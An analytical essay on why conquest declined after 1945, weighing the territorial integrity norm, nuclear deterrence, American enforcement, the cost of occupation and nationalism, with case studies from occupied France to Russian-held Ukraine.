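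Garrisons are much less useful against an attacker that is willing to fight. The Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh had spent decades fortifying their positions when Azerbaijan attacked in 2020. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy tanks, artillery and old Soviet air defences, and in 44 days the Armenians lost most of the land they had held. Whether or not it counts as a conquest, the war is one of the clearest recent examples of a side losing territory partly because its weapons were out of date.

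## Did a rule against conquest cause the decline?

The conquest of whole states became rare after 1945, by which time most governments had promised not to take each other's land by force. Many scholars think the territorial integrity norm, the shared expectation that states will keep this promise, helped cause the decline. Others think governments mainly became more afraid of war. The disagreement matters because a decline that depends on a rule could end if powerful states stopped following it.

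### The rule in treaties

States made their first general promise against conquest in 1919, in Article 10 of the Covenant of the League of Nations. Members undertook to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territorial integrity and political independence. President Woodrow Wilson had pressed for the article, but the US Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the Covenant, partly because senators feared Article 10 would drag the country into foreign wars. The League had no army, and each member could decide how much help to give a victim.

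In 1928 the American Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg, and the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, negotiated a pact whose parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy. More than 60 states eventually joined. The Kellogg–Briand Pact did not mention territory and had no means of enforcement.

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 despite having joined the pact. Kellogg's successor, Henry Stimson, announced in January 1932 that the United States would not recognise gains made by breaking the pact, and the League's members soon adopted the same policy. Japan stayed in Manchuria until 1945. Britain recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1938. The United States, however, never recognised the Soviet Union's annexation of the Baltic states.

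Japan had never declared war in Manchuria and called the fighting an "incident". The United Nations Charter of 1945 left less room for this excuse because Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", whether or not anyone calls it a war. The Security Council can impose sanctions on a violator or authorise military action, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

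In Cairo in 1964, the Organisation of African Unity resolved that its members would respect the borders they had at independence. Colonial officials had drawn many of those borders through ethnic groups, so almost every new state could have claimed land from a neighbour or faced a claim itself. Morocco and Somalia, which both had large claims, rejected the resolution. Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, Martin Kimani, recalled it at the Security Council in February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

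### The case that the norm mattered

The political scientist Mark Zacher made the best-known case for the norm in a 2001 article, *The Territorial Integrity Norm*. In his account, the norm emerged between 1919 and 1945, was generally accepted by the mid-1970s and then became part of more and more international agreements. He largely credited Western democracies, whose leaders had come to see conquest as a cause of world wars and a violation of self-determination.

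Zacher also counted territorial conflicts between states since 1648. Goettlich (2025) reprints the totals in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, and the last two columns of the table are derived from them.

| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share | Redistributions per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.3 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 2.4 |
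| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.2 |

Redistributions were about as frequent after 1945 as in the nineteenth century, and were much more frequent only between 1918 and 1945. But there were many more states after 1945, so the risk to an average state fell by about two thirds. Based on the Correlates of War list of states, there were roughly 0.5 redistributions per 100 state-years in 1816–1917 and fewer than 0.2 in 1946–2000.

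The fall in the share of conflicts in which territory changed hands, from about 80 per cent to 30, is better evidence for a norm, because it concerns conflicts that had already started. Fear of war can stop a government from attacking, but it does not explain why a winning attacker would withdraw without taking land. Some of the fall may be an artefact of the records, since historians of the seventeenth century are more likely to record a conflict in which a province changed hands than one that changed nothing. The superpowers and the United Nations also stopped many wars after 1945 before either side had won.

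*The Vanishing Peace*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, found that most wars between states used to end quickly in a peace treaty, often one that gave the winner land. Since the Second World War, fewer than a third have ended in a treaty, and those treaties generally restore the old border or send the dispute to arbitration. The dissertation argues that the norm against conquest gave losers a reason to hold out, because a winner who simply annexes land now faces severe consequences, while a loser who signs the land away can't try to retake it later without itself breaking the norm.

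If this is right, neighbours whose border was settled before the war should find it easier to sign a treaty than neighbours who already disputed theirs, because both sides of a settled border know which line other governments will support. The dissertation found this pattern after 1919 and the opposite pattern before. That is fairly strong evidence for the norm, because a general fear of war probably wouldn't make the chance of a treaty depend on the legal status of the old border.

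Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, emphasise the 1928 pact. In *The Internationalists* (2017) they argue that international law used to reward conquest, because a state that won land in a war became its legal owner whatever its reasons for fighting. After the pact, a conqueror could hold the land it took but not legally own it. They point out that the victors of the Second World War reversed most of the conquests made since 1928. Ethiopia and Albania regained their independence, for instance, and China regained Manchuria.

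But Japan also lost Taiwan and Korea, which it had taken in 1895 and 1910, and the Soviet Union kept the Baltic states and eastern Poland. Whether a state won the war evidently mattered at least as much as the date of its conquests.

Fazal thinks the norm also needed an enforcer, and that after 1945 this was mainly the United States. Kuwait is the clearest case. The Security Council declared Iraq's annexation void within a week of the invasion, and the United States led the coalition that reversed it. Kuwait's oil gave the United States another reason to fight, so the case can't show that the norm alone was enough to make it act. But the norm probably made it easier to assemble a coalition of more than 30 countries, including Syria, which rarely sided with the United States.

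The United States has enforced the rule selectively. It tolerated Indonesia's conquest of East Timor in 1975, and in 2019 it recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights. According to Fazal's book, even Wilson took "territorial integrity" to rule out annexation but not occupation or replacing a government.

### Do governments avoid taking land, or avoid war?

Altman argues in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that most of the evidence that a norm reduced conquest does not hold up with better data. The norm applies to reefs and hilltops too, so it should have discouraged small seizures as much as large invasions, yet small seizures continued after 1945. Altman concludes that conquest changed because war declined, and that governments have become more reluctant to risk war but not to move borders.

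Defenders of the norm can reply that minor violations of any rule often go unpunished. Drivers go slightly over the speed limit when they know the police will ignore it, but the limit still slows them down. If other governments punish only major conquests, ambitious states should turn to minor ones, which is what Altman found. But this reply makes the norm's effect hard to distinguish from that of the fear of war, since either would lead states to make small seizures in empty places.

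To get around this problem, *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* (Hensel and Frederick, 2017) measures the norm by the treaties that states had joined. It counts multilateral treaties with at least five members and separates two kinds of promise. Some treaties, like the League Covenant, only forbid taking territory by force. Others, like the 1976 treaty among South-East Asian states, contain a broader promise to respect each other's territory. Most of these broader treaties date from after 1960. The table gives the paper's results for the average number of promises per state, using territorial claims from 1816 to 2001.

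| Outcome | As promises not to use force spread | As broader promises spread |
|---|---|---|
| New territorial claims | More | Fewer |
| Deadly clashes over a claim | More | No clear change |
| Claims that ended in conquest | No clear change | Fewer |
| Claims settled by agreement | Fewer | Fewer |

Conquest therefore became less likely as broader promises spread, but deadly clashes did not. This is some evidence against Altman's view, because if conquest declined only because war did, we would expect less fighting over claims too. It doesn't refute him, since most deadly clashes fall far short of war. The same results are also some evidence against the simplest version of the norm explanation, because promises not to use force, like those in the Covenant and the Charter, had no such effect.

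One more broader promise per state was associated with a fall of about 93 per cent in the expected number of new claims, which is too large an effect to attribute to treaties. The number of these promises per state rose steadily from the 1960s onwards, so it also reflects decolonisation, the growth of trade and anything else that changed in those decades.

Comparing pairs of rivals in the same years partly avoids this problem. When two rivals shared one more of the broader promises, the odds that their dispute would end in conquest in a given year were about two thirds lower. But states that join a treaty together may already be on better terms than states that don't. Hensel and Frederick also found no claim that ended in conquest while both states were democracies. That fits Zacher's account, but also the older finding that democracies rarely fight each other.

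### What else changed in 1945?

The Charter took effect in October 1945, two months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when American factories produced about half of the world's manufactured goods. Nuclear weapons could explain the decline in large invasions, because attacking a nuclear power or its ally might end in catastrophe. American predominance could also explain it, since the strongest state wanted little new territory and had troops or allies near many likely victims. Comparing the years before and after 1945 cannot separate these causes from the norm, because all three began at about the same time and persisted. A variable for "after 1945", like the one in Fazal's 2004 model, measures their combined effect. Separating them requires cases where one was present without the others. Most African states had no nuclear protection and no American garrison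 after independence, but hardly any of their borders were changed by force. This suggests that the norm mattered, although African armies were also weak, and governments that feared secession at home had other reasons to leave borders alone.

Lemke's *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, however, found that in the developing world, state death became less likely after 1945 for territorial contenders but not for sovereign states. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if the norm had caused the decline, because the norm protects recognised states but not contenders. The earlier finding that sovereign states became safer did not hold when Lemke excluded the developed world.

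One reason may be that such a sample contains few of the earlier deaths. Of the 40 deaths on the Correlates of War list up to 1945, only nine occurred outside Europe and Japan. All four violent deaths that Fazal counts since then occurred in the developing world. Leaving out the developed countries removes most of the deaths before 1945 and none of the violent ones afterwards, which makes any decline much harder to detect. Lemke's data also include collapses, which a rule against conquest could not have prevented and which may further obscure a decline.

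His result still narrows the case for the norm. The risk fell most clearly in Europe, where nuclear weapons and American alliances also had their greatest influence. If contenders became safer without any rule to protect them, something besides the norm must have reduced the danger. The end of colonial expansion is a plausible cause.

### An older rule among empires

Kerry Goettlich, who teaches international politics in London, disagrees with Zacher, Hathaway and Shapiro that there were few effective limits on conquest before the First World War. Between 1815 and 1914 no European state conquered land from another's established colonies, even though there were 14 wars within Europe and European armies were conquering much of Africa and Asia. Goettlich calls this new restraint an "etiquette of thieves". In the previous century, competition over colonies had led to about one in seven wars between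 European states.

On this account, European governments regarded one another as civilised and therefore entitled to legal treatment, which they denied to the peoples they colonised. They also increasingly agreed on exact boundary lines, which made violations easy to identify. Inside Europe, nationalists could justify war as a way to unite a divided people, but hardly anyone thought this argument applied to a border between two colonies.

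Goettlich examines two occasions when the restraint nearly failed. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, near Afghanistan's border. Britain, which controlled Afghanistan's foreign relations, came close to declaring war, but a joint commission kept drawing the boundary. Russia kept Panjdeh and gave up other land in exchange. In 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda on the upper Nile ahead of a much larger Anglo-Egyptian army. The British and French governments argued at length about who already had legal title, and France withdrew without a fight.

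Fashoda is weaker evidence for a rule than Panjdeh is. Goettlich accepts that France gave way because it was not ready to fight Britain, and a weaker state may withdraw without following a rule. At Panjdeh, Russia had troops on the ground and still gave something in return for the land it kept.

The etiquette also had narrow limits. The European powers promised in 1856 to respect the territory of the Ottoman Empire, but they kept taking parts of it, including what is now Libya, which Italy conquered in 1911–12. The United States took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898, though Goettlich's claim covers only European powers.

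If Goettlich is right, shared rules already limited conquest before the treaties of 1919, 1928 and 1945, so those treaties deserve less credit for the decline than their admirers give them. But his example also supports the general claim that rules matter, because it predates nuclear weapons. Hathaway and Shapiro could fairly answer that the old rules let a victor keep what it had won and protected only states accepted as members of the international system. Goettlich agrees that the prohibition after 1945 was the first to apply to every state.

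### The war in Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine is the largest challenge to the norm since 1945. Vladimir Putin said in 2008 that Ukraine was "not even a state", and in February 2022 that Russia had created it. The invasion began with an advance on Kyiv. If the advance had succeeded, Ukraine would probably have ceased to be an independent state. After it failed, Russia announced in September 2022 that it was annexing the regions of Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, most of which it controlled only in part.

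Russian control of Ukrainian territory peaked in the first month of the full-scale war at about 160,000 square kilometres, or 27 per cent of the country, according to 凤凰网's *俄控制乌克兰领土降至20%* (2026), a Chinese news report based on data from two American think tanks. By February 2023 Ukrainian counterattacks had reduced this to 17 or 18 per cent. It then rose slowly to 19 or 20 per cent, where it has stayed through 2026. Russia and the forces it backed already held about 7 per cent before the invasion, so Russia has gained roughly an eighth of the country in nearly five years of war. CFR's *War in Ukraine* estimates that the war has caused more than a million casualties.

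Other governments condemned the annexations but did not reverse them. In October 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to declare them invalid. Western governments armed Ukraine, restricted trade with Russia and froze its central bank's reserves. Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium, holds about 210 billion euros of the frozen assets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US envoys pitch 30-km buffer zone to Putin in 3-hour meeting*. China and India bought more Russian oil, which softened the sanctions' effect. No coalition sent armies, as one had for Kuwait, because Russia has nuclear weapons. Russia also has a veto in the Security Council.

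Neither the norm nor the risk of war deterred Russia, and Putin seems to have expected a quick victory. The invasion therefore doesn't favor Altman's explanation over Zacher's, and one violation is little evidence of how many other invasions the norm has prevented. Ukraine survived mainly because its army fought. Foreign weapons helped it keep fighting, and governments supplied them partly out of principle and partly because they feared Russia would threaten them next.

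The peace negotiations of late 2026 show how much governments still care about formal title to land. In September the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner offered Putin a 30-kilometre buffer zone in the Donbas (the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk), from which both armies would withdraw. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) reports that in October the United States proposed a demilitarised zone there, with eased sanctions for Russia and EU membership for Ukraine if it gave up joining NATO.

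In November, American negotiators suggested redrawing Ukraine's regional boundaries, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. envoys propose redrawing Ukrainian oblast lines* (2026). Putin could then claim on paper to control all of Donetsk and Luhansk, while Ukraine kept the cities it still holds.

President Volodymyr Zelensky has said he would accept a freeze along the current front line but would never recognise the occupied land as Russian, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua's *США пропонували демілітаризовані зони на Донбасі та Кінбурнській косі* (2026). *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia still demanded the rest of Donetsk when talks opened there on 10 November, and that its delegation wanted to discuss Europe's security order instead of a ceasefire. The talks ended the next day without a breakthrough. American, European and Ukrainian officials met online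 on 4 December to prepare for another round, but *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that it had no date. Britain and France accused Russia of "blatant stalling tactics" the same day.

### Should other states recognise Russia's gains?

Fazal's essay *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm against conquest as central to the post-1945 order but weakening. Fazal expects more governments to be tempted by conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land after the war, especially if other states recognise the transfer. IPQ's *The Catastrophic Consequences of Peace* (2025) argues that accepting Ukraine's territorial losses would end that order.

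*The Price of Peace in Ukraine* (Peter Slezkine and Joshua Shifrinson, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026) denies that international order ever rested on a consistently enforced norm against conquest, which it calls "more aspirational than essential". It points out that the system survived when Israel took the Golan Heights, North Vietnam took South Vietnam and Indonesia took East Timor. It also cites Altman's finding that successful conquests were more frequent for much of the post-war period than in the 1930s and 1940s. But that finding is based on the number of conquests, so taking a reef counts as much as taking Poland.

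They propose that Russia and Ukraine both recognise a new border close to the final front line. Ukraine would give up its legal claim to the land beyond that border, and Russia its claim to the parts of the annexed regions it has not captured. They argue that unsettled borders often lead to war, whereas recent border agreements among Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan have made Central Asia more stable. A recognised border would also make it clearer who had broken the peace, so sanctions could return quickly.

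Their argument against non-recognition is partly convincing. Refusing to recognise the annexation of Crimea did not stop Putin from invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. They also say that refusing to recognise the annexation of the Baltic states achieved nothing, because the other 12 Soviet republics became independent in 1991 as well. East Timor is a better example in favour of non-recognition. Few governments recognised Indonesia's annexation, the United Nations kept the question open, and the territory became independent after a UN-run vote in 1999.

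If legal recognition does little to restrain governments, the proposal to recognise a new border can't be expected to restrain Russia much either. Russia had already accepted Ukraine's borders in a 1997 friendship treaty and a 2003 border treaty. A new border might last longer if Russia were more satisfied with it or Ukraine were better armed, but recognition alone has already failed.

Goettlich takes a position between the two sides. He thinks widespread recognition of Russia's gains would erode the absolute ban on annexation, but doubts that every limit would disappear with it. Russia has justified its claims partly by the self-determination of people in eastern Ukraine, an argument it could hardly use in Mongolia, where few Russians live. He also notes that many non-Western governments that refused to take sides in the war still endorse the principle of territorial integrity. The nineteenth-century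 precedent for such a partial rule is discouraging, since the Ottoman Empire was also promised territorial integrity and still lost territory.

American policy may matter more than the terms of any settlement in Ukraine. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) warn in *Might Unmakes Right* that Donald Trump's threats to take territory by force, including Greenland, undermine the prohibition that began with the 1928 pact. A lasting change in American policy would also help separate the causes that arrived together in 1945. The United States would still be powerful and nuclear weapons would still exist, so if conquest became more common after American governments stopped opposing it, the norm and its enforcement would look more important than Altman allows.

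## Did nationalism and the cost of occupation make conquest unprofitable?

Even a government that ignores the rule against conquest has to control the territory it seizes. A common view in international relations is that modern nationalism has made this so expensive that conquering a developed country is no longer profitable. The main evidence against that view is German rule in Western Europe during the Second World War, when Germany took an enormous amount from countries with educated, patriotic populations and needed few troops to do so.

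### The conqueror's balance

A conqueror gains whatever it can extract from a territory, such as taxes, goods and labour, and has to pay for the soldiers who hold the place. Let *e* be the share of the territory's annual output that the conqueror takes, *n* the number of occupying soldiers per resident, and *k* the yearly cost of one soldier divided by the territory's output per resident. The occupation yields a surplus if

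*e > n × k*.

France in 1941 is a good example. After its defeat in June 1940, a French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain moved to Vichy and cooperated with Germany. Germany charged it 400 million francs a day for the "costs of occupation", then lowered this to 300 million in May 1941 because it could not spend all the money. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* puts the 1941 payments at 144 billion francs, or 37 per cent of French output, so *e* was 0.37.

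If Germany needed 20 soldiers to hold every 1,000 French residents, and each soldier cost three times French output per head, then *n × k* is 0.02 × 3, or 0.06, and Germany gained 31 per cent of French output after expenses. Both figures are assumptions, and probably too high, since White notes that Germany needed few troops to keep control. The cost of holding the country would have had to be six times as high to cancel the profit. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) also concludes that the charges far exceeded the real cost of the occupation. Germany spent much of the money on its war against the Soviet Union, according to Scherner and White in *Paying for Hitler's War*.

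The same calculation gives a very different answer for Afghanistan in 2011. The United States had about 100,000 soldiers there among some 30 million people, so *n* was only 0.003. But each soldier cost roughly a million dollars a year, more than 1,500 times Afghan output per head, so the war cost about five times Afghanistan's annual output. The United States was not trying to make a profit, but it could not have extracted enough to make one. A rich country can lose money occupying a poor one even if there is little resistance.

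### What Germany extracted

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman used German rule in Europe and several other occupations to argue that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies. Richer countries have more to take. Their people also depend on wages and shops, so an occupier can force them to choose between working and starving, whereas peasants can feed themselves. Railways and telephones help the occupier's police as well as the resistance.

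Germany's accounts largely support this. In *Exploitation and destruction in Nazi-occupied Europe*, Klemann calculates that occupied countries contributed 93.6 billion Reichsmarks to the German war effort by the end of 1944. Adding unpaid booty and forced labour brings the total to 118.2 billion, or nearly 29 per cent of what the war cost Germany. The table gives Klemann's figures for three regions, excluding booty and forced labour.

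| Region | Contribution (billion Reichsmarks) | Population (million) | Contribution per head (Reichsmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 75.6 | 64.6 | 1,170 |
| Balkans | 4.5 | 10.8 | 420 |
| Eastern Europe | 9.3 | 104.0 | 90 |

Western Europeans contributed 13 times as much per head to Germany as Eastern Europeans, although before the war they had produced only about twice as much. The true gap was smaller, because Germany relied more on seizures and forced labour in the East. In the West, Germany mostly left factories running and bought their output with money taken from the occupied countries' own treasuries and central banks. In the East, it stripped the land of food and workers and destroyed what its retreating armies could not carry.

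Germany was far more brutal in Poland and the occupied Soviet Union than in France, yet it got less from them, which is evidence against the idea that ruthlessness makes conquest profitable. Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies* notes that the plundering also provoked partisan warfare in the East. People in the West had a reason to cooperate because they could usually expect to live if they did, but cooperation offered much less protection in the East. To profit, a conqueror apparently needs to be ruthless towards those who resist and fairly predictable towards everyone else.

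Judging by the size of their economies, the western countries alone should have supplied about 40 per cent of what Germany needed for the war, but Germany took less. Klemann attributes the shortfall to a lack of coal and raw materials, which Germany kept for itself, rather than to sabotage. The round-ups of workers also backfired, because for every person taken to Germany, two others went into hiding.

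France's occupation payments to Germany over four years came to 111 per cent of its 1939 output, compared with 25 per cent for the indemnity that Germany imposed in 1871. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the burden was equivalent to cutting consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years. France returned to the list of states in 1944, so a count of permanent state deaths would leave out this occupation.

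### Was Western Europe unusually easy to exploit?

Liberman studied five sets of occupations, including Japan's empire and the Soviet bloc. Germany made no significant gains from occupying Belgium in the First World War, and neither did France and Belgium from the first phase of their occupation of the Ruhr in 1923. Liberman argues that this was because the occupiers were not ruthless enough. According to *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a sceptical review of his book in Times Higher Education, his overall estimate is that a resentful conquered country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

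Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objects that these cases are a biased sample. An occupier can only exploit a country it has conquered, and people who fight hard against an invasion will probably also resist an occupation. France collapsed in six weeks and then cooperated. Germany never conquered Britain, so we don't know how much it could have extracted there.

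This is a good objection, but the sample includes some populations that resisted occupation. Millions of Koreans joined protests against Japanese rule in 1919. Japan killed thousands of them and ruled Korea for another 26 years.

The Soviet case supports Liberman less strongly. The Soviet Union removed a lot of machinery from East Germany after 1945, but later it subsidised its allies. Brooks cites a RAND Corporation estimate that the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet output in 1980, with nearly two thirds of that spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report that put the subsidies at 17 billion dollars a year shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov. Liberman replies that the allies spent more than that on their own armies, which served Soviet purposes. But those armies might not have fought hard for Moscow.

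Whether people resisted also depended on how long they expected the occupation to last. Pétain and his ministers thought that Britain would soon surrender and leave Germany in charge of Europe, so they saw no point in holding out. Many French people agreed. Resistance grew after the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, when it became plausible that the occupation would end. Liberman thinks that occupied Europe might have gone on working for Germany indefinitely if the Allies had not liberated it. But the war also increased what Germany demanded from the occupied countries, so four years of war are a poor guide to how a long peace under German rule would have gone.

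Both sides agree that conquest usually loses money once the response of other states is included. Germany's gains in France did not save it from a coalition stronger than Germany and all its conquests combined. Liberman left these costs out to test whether an occupation could pay for itself. If it can, fear of other armies does more to prevent conquest than fear of the conquered population.

### Is a modern economy harder to seize?

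Brooks accepts that popular resistance is not inevitable, but argues that advanced economies have become less rewarding to conquer even if nobody resists. A conqueror could once ship grain and machinery home, but much of the wealth of a country like Japan or the Netherlands now depends on what its people know, and the most skilled people are also the best able to leave. Modern machines are of limited use without workers trained to run them.

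A conqueror would also struggle to keep such an economy inventive. Investors fund risky ideas only if they trust the government not to confiscate the proceeds, and an invader has no parliament or courts to make its promises credible. The invader must also watch the population for disloyalty. An overseer can tell whether a miner is digging, but not whether an engineer is solving a problem. Closer supervision tends to reduce innovation, so it would damage the economy the conqueror wanted to take.

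Production has also spread across borders. A conqueror that captures a car company may find that its engines come from one country and its gearboxes from another. Building or buying the missing parts would cost money, and foreign firms would look for safer suppliers. Financial wealth can move even faster. When Iraqi troops searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in 1990, the money had already gone abroad electronically.

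According to an older version of this argument, a conqueror could not allow the photocopiers, computers and foreign travel that a modern economy depends on, because they would also spread subversion. Liberman replied persuasively that the same technology helps the police. Surveillance has become much cheaper since he wrote, and AI may make it cheaper still.

Brooks's case rests on reasoning about incentives, because nobody has conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945. It also applies only to the richest countries, since an invader can still seize resources that cannot be moved, such as Kuwait's oil or the farmland of southern Ukraine. Nor can it explain the post-war decline as a whole, because production became global mainly from the 1970s, when the conquest of whole states had already been rare for a generation. At most, the globalization of production gave rich countries another reason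 not to attack one another.

### How nationalism raises the cost of holding territory

Nationalism is the belief that a people should have its own state. For most of history, peasants had little reason to care which ruler taxed them, and a conqueror who won over or replaced the local nobility could usually count on everyone else to obey. Newspapers and compulsory schooling changed this in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Children learned a standard language and a national history, and came to think of millions of strangers as their own people. Such loyalties last for decades, even after an army surrenders.

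Political scientist Keith Darden argues that the first schools to reach a population have a particularly lasting effect, because families pass on what they learned. He compares Galicia and Transcarpathia, on opposite sides of the Carpathian mountains. Many Ukrainian children in Galicia, under Austrian rule, attended schools that taught them to be Ukrainian, while those in Transcarpathia, under Hungarian rule, did not. The people were otherwise similar, but in the 1940s Galicia produced a large nationalist insurgency against Soviet rule and Transcarpathia hardly any.

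Resistance raises *n*, the number of soldiers an occupier needs. In 1995 James Quinlivan of RAND suggested, from cases like Malaya and Northern Ireland, that a serious insurgency may require about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so that ratio would have meant half a million, but the United States had roughly 150,000 soldiers there. France had more than 400,000 soldiers in Algeria in the late 1950s, or over 40 per 1,000 residents, and largely defeated the guerrillas in the field. It still withdrew in 1962, because most Algerians wanted independence and French voters no longer wanted to keep fighting to prevent it.

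Sending more soldiers may not help an occupier if those soldiers know little about the local population. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments and occupiers won about four fifths of these wars before the First World War but only about two fifths afterwards. Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation for the decline. Nineteenth-century soldiers walked and got much of their food from the villages they passed through, so they learned who lived there. Modern soldiers travel in armoured vehicles and live on supplies from large bases. They know less about the population and find it harder to tell guerrillas from civilians, so they punish the wrong people and create more enemies.

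Lyall and Wilson found that armies with more vehicles per soldier did worse against insurgents. In their comparison of two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04, the 4th Infantry Division, which had many more vehicles, faced a worse insurgency than the 101st Airborne, which patrolled more on foot. This is suggestive, but the 4th's area included Saddam Hussein's home region around Tikrit, which could also explain the difference. The long-run trend is also hard to attribute to vehicles, because armies mechanised in the same decades in which nationalism spread to the colonies and guerrillas acquired foreign sponsors and better rifles. Those changes should have made insurgents harder to defeat.

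If mechanisation does matter, the equipment that wins an invasion can make the country harder to hold. This complicates the usual idea of military lag, since an army may be ahead in its ability to invade but behind in its ability to occupy.

In *Occupational Hazards* (2008), David Edelstein examined 26 completed occupations since 1815 and judged seven of them, or 27 per cent, successful. He counted an occupation as a success if the occupier secured its interests at a reasonable cost and didn't have to come back. The best-known of the seven are the American occupations of Japan and western Germany, where people feared the Soviet Union and so had a reason to put up with American troops. They also believed that the Americans would eventually leave.

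This low success rate is weak evidence about conquest, because Edelstein includes only occupiers that did not intend to keep the territory. A conqueror can't reassure people by promising to leave, which should make its task harder. But it can use methods that a temporary occupier usually won't, such as deporting the population or bringing in settlers, and it doesn't need to leave a stable government behind.

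### Why half of the dead states came back

Fazal found that about half of the states that died violently were later restored. This matters for the selection argument because a bankrupt firm hardly ever returns under its old name. Fazal attributes the restorations partly to nationalist resistance, which makes conquered territory more expensive to keep.

Foreign armies deserve at least as much credit as nationalism for restoring conquered states. Many of the restored states were eliminated between 1936 and 1945 and returned because the Allies defeated Germany, Italy and Japan. Neither the Norwegian nor the Dutch resistance could have driven out the German army. Nationalism made a difference after the Allied victory. The Allies had governments in exile to reinstate and populations that wanted them back, so restoring the old states was the obvious choice.

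Russia crushed large uprisings in Poland in 1830–31 and 1863–64, and Poland became independent only in 1918, after all three empires that had partitioned it collapsed. Lithuanian partisans fought Soviet rule from 1944. The Soviet authorities killed about 20,000 of them and deported many more civilians, and organised resistance had ended by 1953. Lithuania regained its independence in 1991 without a guerrilla war, because the Soviet government was collapsing.

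In both countries the conqueror won every battle against the resistance and held the land for decades. Nationalism kept the wish for a state alive until an opportunity came. It can therefore make state death less permanent, but that would be little comfort to a government deciding how to avoid defeat, because neither the Polish king who lost his throne in 1795 nor most of the officials who governed Lithuania in 1940 lived to see the restoration.

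Nationalism hinders a conqueror only if the conquered people regard the conqueror as foreign. Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, and Hanover never regained its sovereignty. Some Hanoverians stayed loyal to their exiled king, but most came to see themselves as Germans and could be patriotic citizens of the new German Empire. Nationalism therefore helped Prussia absorb its conquests, as it helped the new Kingdom of Italy absorb Tuscany and Naples.

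### Does this explain why conquest declined?

The dates don't fit this explanation very well. By 1939 most of Europe had had mass schooling for at least two generations, and Germany conquered it anyway. If nationalism deterred conquest, fewer states should have died between 1936 and 1945. Hitler may have been unusually reckless, and other leaders may have learned from his failure. But Germany failed because it lost to the Allied armies, so those leaders would have learned mostly about the danger of fighting such armies, not about the cost of occupation.

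Nationalism explains the decline of conquest better outside Europe than within it. Before 1914, small colonial forces could hold large parts of Africa and Asia, often with locally recruited soldiers. After 1945, independence movements made the same territories far more expensive to govern, as France discovered in Indochina and Algeria. This helps explain why the former colonial powers did not return to conquer weak new states in the 1960s, although Britain and France also had less money by then and faced American and Soviet opposition.

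Some governments have held hostile territory since 1945 by accepting heavy losses or inflicting them on the people living there. Indonesia ruled East Timor for 24 years, during which more than 100,000 people out of a population of about 650,000 died from violence, hunger and disease. Indonesia left only after an economic crisis brought down its dictator, Suharto. China has kept Tibet since the 1950s despite a major revolt in 1959.

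A conqueror can also avoid resistance by choosing land with few people, as in many of the small seizures Altman counted. Conquerors may choose such land because they fear resistance, but they may also choose it because they fear war.

An attacker can avoid resistance if the inhabitants of the land it takes flee or are expelled. Turkey has faced no insurgency in northern Cyprus since most of the Greek Cypriots there fled or were expelled in 1974. Azerbaijan has no Armenian population left to police in Nagorno-Karabakh. If resistance were the main obstacle to conquest, more governments could have removed it by driving people out. Their restraint suggests that something else held them back, perhaps the risk of a larger war or moral revulsion at expelling people.

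### Russian rule in occupied Ukraine

Russia is trying to reduce resistance in the parts of Ukraine it occupies by turning a hostile or divided population into a Russian one. Schools teach the Russian curriculum, including the official version of the war, and have pushed out most teaching in Ukrainian. Residents need a Russian passport to get a pension, register property or receive much of their medical care. The Russian government said it had issued about 3.5 million passports in Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia by March 2025. A decree that month told Ukrainians without Russian papers to regularise their status or leave by September.

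Russia's security services detain people they suspect of loyalty to Ukraine, and UN investigators have documented widespread torture. Many of those most likely to resist have left. In Kherson in March 2022, crowds waved Ukrainian flags in front of Russian soldiers, who eventually dispersed them with tear gas and gunfire. Partisans have since killed some officials who worked for Russia, and they pass the locations of Russian units to the Ukrainian army, but no large insurgency has developed.

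Russia also pays its own citizens to move in. It offers mortgages at 2 per cent interest in the four regions, while ordinary borrowers have faced rates of over 20 per cent. Teachers who relocate can receive a bonus of 2 million roubles. In Mariupol the authorities have declared thousands of empty flats ownerless and taken them over. Owners who fled often have to return in person with Russian documents to keep their homes. If the settlers stay, they will make the territory harder for Ukraine to reabsorb, even if Russia later weakens.

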